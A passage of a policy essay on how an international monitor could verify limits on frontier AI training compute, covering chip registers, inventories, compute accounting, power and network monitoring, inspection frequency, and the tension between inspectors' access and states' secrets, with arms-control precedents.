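Once the members have agreed on a threshold, the monitor must determine which training runs crossed it. States would begin by declaring their runs, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The monitor needs evidence that the declared runs were as large as their owners say and that there were no undeclared runs.

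*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. A verifier has to confirm that declared work ran as described, that the models and data in it have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A compute monitor could leave out the tests of models and data, but it would still need to know how many chips there are, because even a perfect log of some chips' work would not reveal training runs on chips missing from the list.

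| Step | What the monitor starts with | What it obtains | How sure the result is | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Factory, customs and sales records; declarations | A register of chips, owners and addresses | Good for most chips, with perhaps a million missing | In pieces; no international register |
| Confirm the count | The register, inspectors, cameras | A checked inventory for each site | High while the cameras keep working | Yes |
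| Establish use | Operators' logs, sensors, network records, re-run samples | The compute behind each job, and an unexplained remainder | Fair with a cooperative operator, weak against a determined state | Pilots only |
| Look for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity data, tips, intelligence | Places to investigate | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Yes, for large sites |

### Finding the chips

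In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend that a monitor track chips rather than search for data centres. A training run can be split across several small sites, and a covert data centre may go unnoticed, but nearly all AI chips pass through a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point to ASML and to Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

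The monitor would begin with paperwork, such as production figures, customs records, sales contracts and the states' own declarations. It would enter each new chip in a register and update the entry as the chip moved from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre.

Existing records would fill much of the register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more work. The chips' locations are harder to find than their owners. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, even though Epoch AI deliberately looked for the largest sites.

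Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device can then answer in the chip's place.

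Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Trade data analysis is deployable now, while a chip register and software-based location checks are near-term, meaning they need engineering but no new science.

### Confirming the count

Inspectors would compare the register with the hardware in the racks at each declared site and install cameras to show whether any chips are removed. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the nuclear equivalent, the physical inventory listing. The operator of a nuclear facility counts and measures all its material and reports the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The IAEA then compares the list with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. A data centre could report its chips, memory and networking equipment in the same way.

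Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing or fake, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of the chips at a site are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips. Whether a gap that size matters depends on the compute threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 79 years to reach 10²⁶.

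Inspecting sites to count their hardware needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start at once if they granted access, and Ansari also rates inspection as deployable. Krawec nevertheless rates the feasibility of hardware inventories as low, because no international body has the power to demand them. Another political obstacle is that governments may object to what inspectors learn about a site while counting.

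An inventory shows that the chips are present, but not whether they were used over the previous month for a forbidden training run or to answer customers' questions.

### Accounting for chip time

Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses, because they charge for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they convert these records into FLOP and report the total for each customer twice a year:

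compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Customers could divide their work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information.

A compute monitor could use the same formula to draw up accounts for a whole data centre, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator would assign every hour of every chip to a declared job. The monitor would check these entries, subtract the confirmed work from what the chips could have done, and determine whether the remainder was large enough for a forbidden run.

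The threshold is easier to check when expressed in chip-days. An H100 at 40% use performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29,000 chip-days and 10²⁶ takes 2.9 million. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 36.5 million chip-days a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP during that year, the monitor has to account for all but 8% of the chips' time, or all but 0.08% for a run of 10²⁴. Larger sites need more exact accounts, because the same hidden run takes up a smaller share of their time.

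Billing records are enough to check a cooperative company. A state that wanted to hide a run could falsify them, so the monitor needs evidence that the operator does not control.

### Devices inside and outside the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari describes two designs that would be harder to tamper with. In one, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold a limited allowance of computation, which a regulator must renew. In the other, a separate guard processor sits with the chip in a tamper-proof case and records what goes in and out. Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another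 four years before enough chips would have the new features.

Some recent chips have a related feature called confidential computing. It isolates a computation so that even the chip's owner cannot read or alter it, and issues a signed report of which code ran. Ansari found in April 2026 that existing versions worked on single chips, whereas a frontier run uses thousands.

Governments would also have to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*). China would have to believe that Nvidia had hidden nothing in the design, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices, which the parties could build from older, simpler components and inspect together. These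 might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install.

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify taps for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of data and sends only the hashes to the monitor, while the operator keeps the data. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the declared work. Any alteration to the data would change its hash. Optical splitters also let the operator see everything the monitor receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

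Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Their taps are meant to make it infeasible to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables. They would not stop the hidden run itself, and someone would also have to make sure that the model does not leave on a disk. Taps between the chips would give more direct evidence of what the chips were computing, but Baker and colleagues list analyzing that traffic among the unsolved problems.

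### Reading the power supply

Every operation uses energy, and a meter clamped to a supply cable does not depend on the operator's software. A monitor could use the meter's readings to estimate how much computation took place or recognise what kind it was.

Estimating the amount is harder than it sounds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

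*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

Here *E* is the energy on the meter, *C* the number of operations, *r* the energy per operation and *E*₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. The monitor can measure only *E*. The operator influences *r*, which depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so many operations at a low *r* can produce the same reading as fewer operations at a high *r*.

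Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, for Nvidia's A100, an older chip, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. With a schedule designed to match the expected energy use, they could hide work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. If the monitor could also re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, and the operator faced further restrictions, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

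A large site could still hide a lot of computation. If the 5.9% figure also held for H100s, the readings could not rule out 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work on a 10,000-chip site after about 20 days, or on a 100,000-chip site after two days. Hiding 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than five years on the smaller site and about six and a half months on the larger one. Kimpson and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the cheater, so the real capacity to hide work may be lower.

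The results are better for recognising training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did its declared work of answering prompts or sitting idle. A statistical model fitted to these recordings, with no examples of training, raised an alarm when the current differed from them. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

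This approach recognises only the permitted work, so a monitor does not have to anticipate every disguise. Classifiers that learn from labelled examples of training can miss disguises they have not learned. Kimpson cites two that reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but whose detection rates fell to about half or less against some unfamiliar disguises.

The new check has its own weak point, the reference recordings. If inspectors leave out some legitimate kind of work, they will notice the mistake because the system raises so many alarms, but if the operator corrupts the recordings, the system can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. One per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips. A large run occupies many chips together, however, so a monitor could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once.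 Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

A meter for the whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They tested eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid training from the software in most five-minute observations. With a full day of readings, the software still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

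These figures come from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. A building meter is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look more closely, but its readings alone are weak evidence of a violation.

### Re-running work and limiting links

A monitor could also repeat part of a training run. During training, the operator would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and keep a record of the data used. The monitor would pick a segment at random, rerun it from the saved copy at its start with the same data and code, and check that the result matched the next saved copy. This would confirm that a declared run was real, and the monitor could then enter the right number of chip-days for it in the accounts.

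Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. This is close to the accuracy needed to rule out a hidden 10²⁴ FLOP on the 100,000-chip site, if each record covers about the same amount of chip time.

Re-running a segment of a training run requires the model, the code and the data, which are a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so it is difficult to find a place to do it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together, and that would release only the result of each check. No such centre exists. Baker and colleagues also want better tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

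Limits on the links between chips would make some training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set takes about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A chip that answers questions sends out only text, at a few bytes per word. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links outside it. At one gigabyte a second, a limit that the US Commerce Department once raised for discussion, a full exchange of updates that would otherwise happen about once a second would take more than two minutes.

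Scher and Thiergart believe that, if inspectors had physical access, small changes to existing technology would be enough to enforce limits on data exchange between chips, and no one would need to see the operator's code. But training methods that exchange updates less often are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The limits would also restrict how operators use their chips, rather than only monitor it. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that also serve as enforcement.

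### Asking the people who work there

A large training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three are technical: security features in chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Each of the six is meant to be able to detect violations on its own, so an operator would have to defeat them all to avoid detection.

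If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of revealing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. The real layers are not quite independent, because taps and power meters both depend on a trusted place to analyse the evidence, and a government that can intimidate its engineers can affect both interviews and whistleblowing.

The personnel methods need the least preparation. Governments have long used them in other fields, and they can help with any part of the problem, including hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small secret project is harder to expose this way because fewer people know about it. Harack and colleagues would not rely mainly on these methods to support an agreement, but think they could be used alongside the technical ones.

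### Looking for undeclared sites

Finding hidden data centres relies more than the other steps do on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes these means from methods that need the suspected country's permission and from those that depend on rules about hardware. A single-purpose monitor would have few such resources and would depend on what its members chose to share.

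Large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, all of which turns into heat. It has cooling towers, which are unusual for a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of US commercial buildings at or below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In tests, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

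Electricity records have similar limits. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, as do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An investigator could check a list of that length. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 chips, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, which would be hard to distinguish from the millions of ordinary businesses with similar demand.

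Deliberate concealment makes all this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first step to fail as the threshold falls. A reliable chip register would help greatly, because the monitor would only have to find chips made before the agreement began.

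Public information can also help a monitor find large training runs. Twice a day, an IAEA database collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. Krawec, who compared 24 IAEA tools with possible uses in AI, rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating. The IAEA also compares its sources with each other, so a false declaration has to agree with inspection results and public evidence to go unnoticed. An AI monitor could compare its sources in the same way from its first day.

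### How often the monitor would have to look

The number of chips and the threshold together determine how quickly a violation can happen. If a site has *n* chips with peak speed *p* and utilisation *u*, it reaches a threshold *T* after

*t* = *T* ÷ (*n* × *p* × *u*)

Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and running at 40% utilization, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At that rate, a training run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.9 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

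| Chips at 40% use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

If inspectors arrive at random, on average every *d* days, the chance that at least one visit falls within a run of *t* days is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*d*). With an average of one visit a month, there would be no visit during a 2.9-day run about 91% of the time. For a 90% chance of visiting during that run, inspectors would have to come every 30 hours on average, compared with every four months for the 290-day run.

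Visits therefore suit small sites and high thresholds. On a site with 100,000 chips or more, inspectors would have to be present constantly, or instruments would have to record continuously and send prompt warnings. Visits are poorly suited to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The six layers Baker and colleagues describe are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and 5,000 chips running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit.

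The time needed to analyse the evidence also matters. A power sensor might react within seconds, but a re-run in a neutral data centre could take days. By then, a short run would be over and its owner could have copied the model. In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that describes the declare-and-monitor agreement, Daley (2026) writes that detection at that point "provides information, not a warning". To give any warning, the monitor would need evidence while the run was still under way.

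The IAEA faces a similar problem and sets goals for how much diverted material it should be able to detect and how quickly. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the values in use, including 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal depends partly on conversion time, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, defines as the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In general, the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent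 fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium.

A compute monitor could treat its threshold as the significant quantity and the time in the table as the conversion time. One month would then be a sensible goal for 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, but too slow on 100,000. The monitor would need a separate goal for each size of site, and would have to revise it whenever the operator installed more or faster chips. The significant quantity would also change, because the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

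Late checks are also less useful for AI because diverted plutonium is still missing at the next inventory, whereas a hidden training run leaves the chips where they were. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that the IAEA in practice gives more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness, and checks the full balance of material at most facilities once a year. An AI monitor that followed this practice would depend entirely on the accuracy of its stored records, and could still discover a hidden run too late.

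The IAEA accepts longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. A compute monitor might similarly inspect less often once it was confident that its chip register was complete. The IAEA also does not treat a missed inspection goal as evidence of diversion. A compute monitor would need the same restraint, because unexplained chip time may come from broken machines or poor records.

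These calculations narrow the choice of inspection frequency, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

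### What could be ready, and when

Researchers disagree about how soon these tools could be used, partly because they make different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters in chips, are the least mature. Development could take about as long as a few companies continue to dominate chip production.

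Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about a complete system. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so within a few years of serious effort, if governments pay for the work. Their assessment allows for efficient training across many sites, rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI.

By late 2026, practical work was still small in scale. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a single rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI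 companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the possible methods into human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure. They find that the methods vary in maturity and call for joint development that both countries can trust.

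A delay matters more for a cap than for a register, because a cap's threshold has to fall over time. If governments took five years to build the system and the threshold had to halve every eight months, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by then, and hidden sites would be much harder to find. The largest runs on a register would still need large buildings, many chips and a great deal of power.

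The MIRI draft has a fallback for the years before the tools are ready. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, operators must switch off any chips whose use the agency cannot verify well enough, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise count complete shutdown as the last resort that makes it technically possible to control known sites. Shutdown is the most reliable method in this literature and needs almost no research. But governments and companies would have to do without chips they rely on every day, which is a great deal to ask for an agreement that offers only early warning.

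## Inspectors' access and the host's secrets

Almost every check on training compute requires a government to let outsiders into its data centres or let their instruments record what happens there. These buildings also hold trade secrets and sometimes military work, so a treaty has to specify how much access inspectors get and what information they may take away.

### The ladder of access powers

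An inspectorate's powers can range from reading what a state sends it to entering buildings the state never declared. Each increase in those powers gives inspectors better evidence and the host less control over what they see.

| Access power | What the monitor may do | For a register of the largest runs | For a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Read a state's own list of chips, sites and runs | Necessary | Necessary |
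| Routine visits | Count chips at declared sites on agreed dates | Necessary | Necessary |
| Continuous remote monitoring | Receive readings from instruments at declared sites | Necessary at the largest sites | Necessary at most sites |
| Short-notice visits | Enter a declared site within days to follow up an anomaly | Necessary | Often too slow |
| Challenge inspections | Inspect a place because another member demands it | Useful in reserve | Useful in reserve |
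| Visits to undeclared sites | Enter a place missing from the declarations | Necessary for large buildings | Necessary for almost any building |

Declarations give the monitor something to check, and routine visits show whether the declared chips exist. The monitor also needs instruments, because a large site can finish a training run between visits. An alarm from an instrument is of little use unless inspectors are allowed to visit the site in response. On a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days, so inspectors who arrived within a week could still give three weeks' warning. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take seven hours and finish before they arrived.

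If inspectors have no access to undeclared sites, a state could comply at every site it declares and train its models elsewhere. Satellites can pick out a building with suspicious cooling towers, but someone may have to go inside to learn whether it contains AI chips or a cryptocurrency mine. The members of a register could limit inspectors' access to buildings that draw more than, say, 10 megawatts. Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need a right to enter almost any commercial property in the country, because a hundred chips in a shipping container could reach the cap in about 290 days.

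A credible monitor therefore needs some power at nearly every level, even to keep a register. Challenge inspections, the partial exception, can also reach undeclared sites, but only if a member is willing to make an accusation, and the monitor should be able to act on its own evidence.

### Why a compliant state may refuse inspectors

A government that turns inspectors away looks guilty, but it may be obeying the treaty and protecting something else. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. They model a bargain between a state that could arm in secret and a rival that could respond by arming too, or by attacking. An agreement saves both sides the cost of that contest, and the savings can reward the first state for its restraint. In simplified notation, it has no reason to cheat secretly if

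δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes a violation in a given period, λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in that period, and k is the programme's cost. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is also the most a cheater can lose. G is the cheater's gain if the programme succeeds, and δ discounts the future.

Suppose that S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and discounting is negligible. If λ is 0.2, inspectors have to catch at least 37.5% of violations. If faster chips raise λ to 0.3 and nothing else changes, inspectors have to catch at least 71%.

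This sets a minimum for τ. The trade-off adds a maximum, because inspectors learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal with inspections is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, the two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With enough access, the rival would see any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The main obstacle in their model is therefore what else the inspectors might see. A register of training runs fits the model loosely. It creates a smaller surplus than a ban, because both countries still pay for the race and avoid only the losses from surprises. But a developer also gains less from a secret run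 when it could have trained the same model openly.

Iraq after the Gulf War is their clearest case. The UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein at the time. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

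To verify Iraq's disarmament, inspectors needed access to sites that Saddam relied on for his survival. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and UNSCOM closed in 1999 without having reassured them. They had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. But Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam was the only thing that kept Iraq from opening every site, and that without it there would have been no war in 2003.

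States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals think could object to an inventory for the same reason.

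### Where data centres fall on the scale

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily an outsider can distinguish the military uses of 24 weapon technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is widely used, that access exposes more of the host's secrets.

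| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits checked largely by satellite | Warships: limits checked by intelligence, without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Anti-satellite weapons are an example, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed to ban them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would disclose too much about other military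 and civilian systems.

Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. They escape the dead zone because they are separate from everything else, so inspectors who visit an enrichment plant learn very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no military objection beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

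Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are large, fixed installations that need a lot of power and cooling. Their uses are closer to those of biotechnology, because one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked a cluster's chips, links and workload could learn how quickly the host country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

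Vaynman and Volpe expect international limits on military AI to fail. The limits they have in mind apply to what AI systems do, so inspectors would have to look inside the software and decide what it was for. Monitoring compute is easier because inspectors only need to know how much training took place, and never have to tell a military model from a civilian one. This moves data centres partly out of the dead zone on the first measure. It doesn't help on the second, because inspectors would still be working in buildings that much of the economy uses.

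Vaynman and Volpe's data contain no direct precedent for a treaty on chips. They left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons in themselves. They note that no international agreement limits the excluded technologies, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them.

NIPP, an American defence think tank, makes a more basic objection, arguing that the American and Chinese governments have both wrongly treated AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and the contest is over its inputs, including compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a stronger objection to a cap than to a register, which would count one of those inputs without restricting competition for it.

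### Showing the answer and hiding the rest

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between inspectors' access and the host's secrecy. In the first round of talks the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own plants, where Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1986 it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. American negotiators knew this system could miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough.

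Under managed access, inspectors in a data centre might read the serial numbers on the chips while the host covered screens and kept the inspectors away from customers' data. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has worked with such rules for decades. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its confidentiality policy has to protect what members tell the organisation while requiring them to disclose enough to demonstrate compliance.

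A confidentiality policy works only if the host trusts the people who apply it. Daley wants a stricter standard, which he calls filterability. The monitoring system would use technical means to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the host could check for itself what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on.

Cryptography offers a way to do this. In the basic exchange that *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes, both sides inspect a piece of code, one side runs it on its private data, and the other receives only the result and proof that the right code ran on the right data. Both sides can check a program line by line to make sure that it stores and sends nothing extra, whereas people remember what they see. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each party kept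 its data private.

The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, which companies developed for commercial customers. Harack thinks this is good enough to begin with for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He proposes a more secure system, but it needs a neutral data centre, which nobody has built. Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture whether filtering would hold up against a state.

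Even a perfect filter has to give the monitor its answers, and together those answers can reveal some of the host's secrets. If 100 sites each sent a weekly yes or no on whether a large run was under way, the monitor would receive 5,200 answers a year. An analyst could use them to work out which sites were idle and how often a laboratory started a new model, and could learn more by comparing the pattern with job advertisements and electricity use.

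Filtering also protects a state's secrets less under a register than under a cap. To comply with a cap, an honest state needs to show only that no forbidden run took place, whereas a register requires it to announce each of its largest projects in advance. Rivals would especially like to know the date and size of those projects. Members could reveal less by declaring sizes in broad bands, but they cannot hide the information altogether, because sharing it is the purpose of the agreement.

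### How much access is enough

Technical experts can estimate what a given amount of access would reveal, but they cannot say how much doubt a government should accept. The test-ban talks of 1963 failed partly because of disagreement over that question. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It demanded seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

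Seven visits rather than three could have made inspectors much more likely to find a secret test. Suppose that 50 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 28% chance of visiting the site of at least one test with three visits, and a 55% chance with seven. Good seismic data would improve both figures. But no calculation shows whether a 28% chance would deter a government from testing, or whether the four additional visits are worth the additional opportunities for spying.

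Doubts about detection also gave opponents of a ban an argument. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, explains that the method was real but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the deception and the consequences for a government that was caught. The negotiations over inspections stalled on procedures and treaty language as well as on the two numbers.

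An agreement on training compute would provoke the same argument, this time about hidden clusters instead of cavities. Daley expects a loop in which governments restrict access for fear of espionage, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic critics use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI analysis would not necessarily break the loop, because it would help a rival extract secrets from the same data the monitor uses to find violations. He suggests testing claims about evasion against assumptions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that critics could not raise the standard each time agreement came close.

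### Inspectors from a rival or from an institution

Governments have to decide whose inspectors to admit. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines a dataset from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

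By this record, a compute monitor for the United States and China would be unusual, because it would give a two-party agreement its own secretariat, but there is still a case for one. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both governments would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. Coe and Vaynman use UNSCOM as an example of how that belief can fail.

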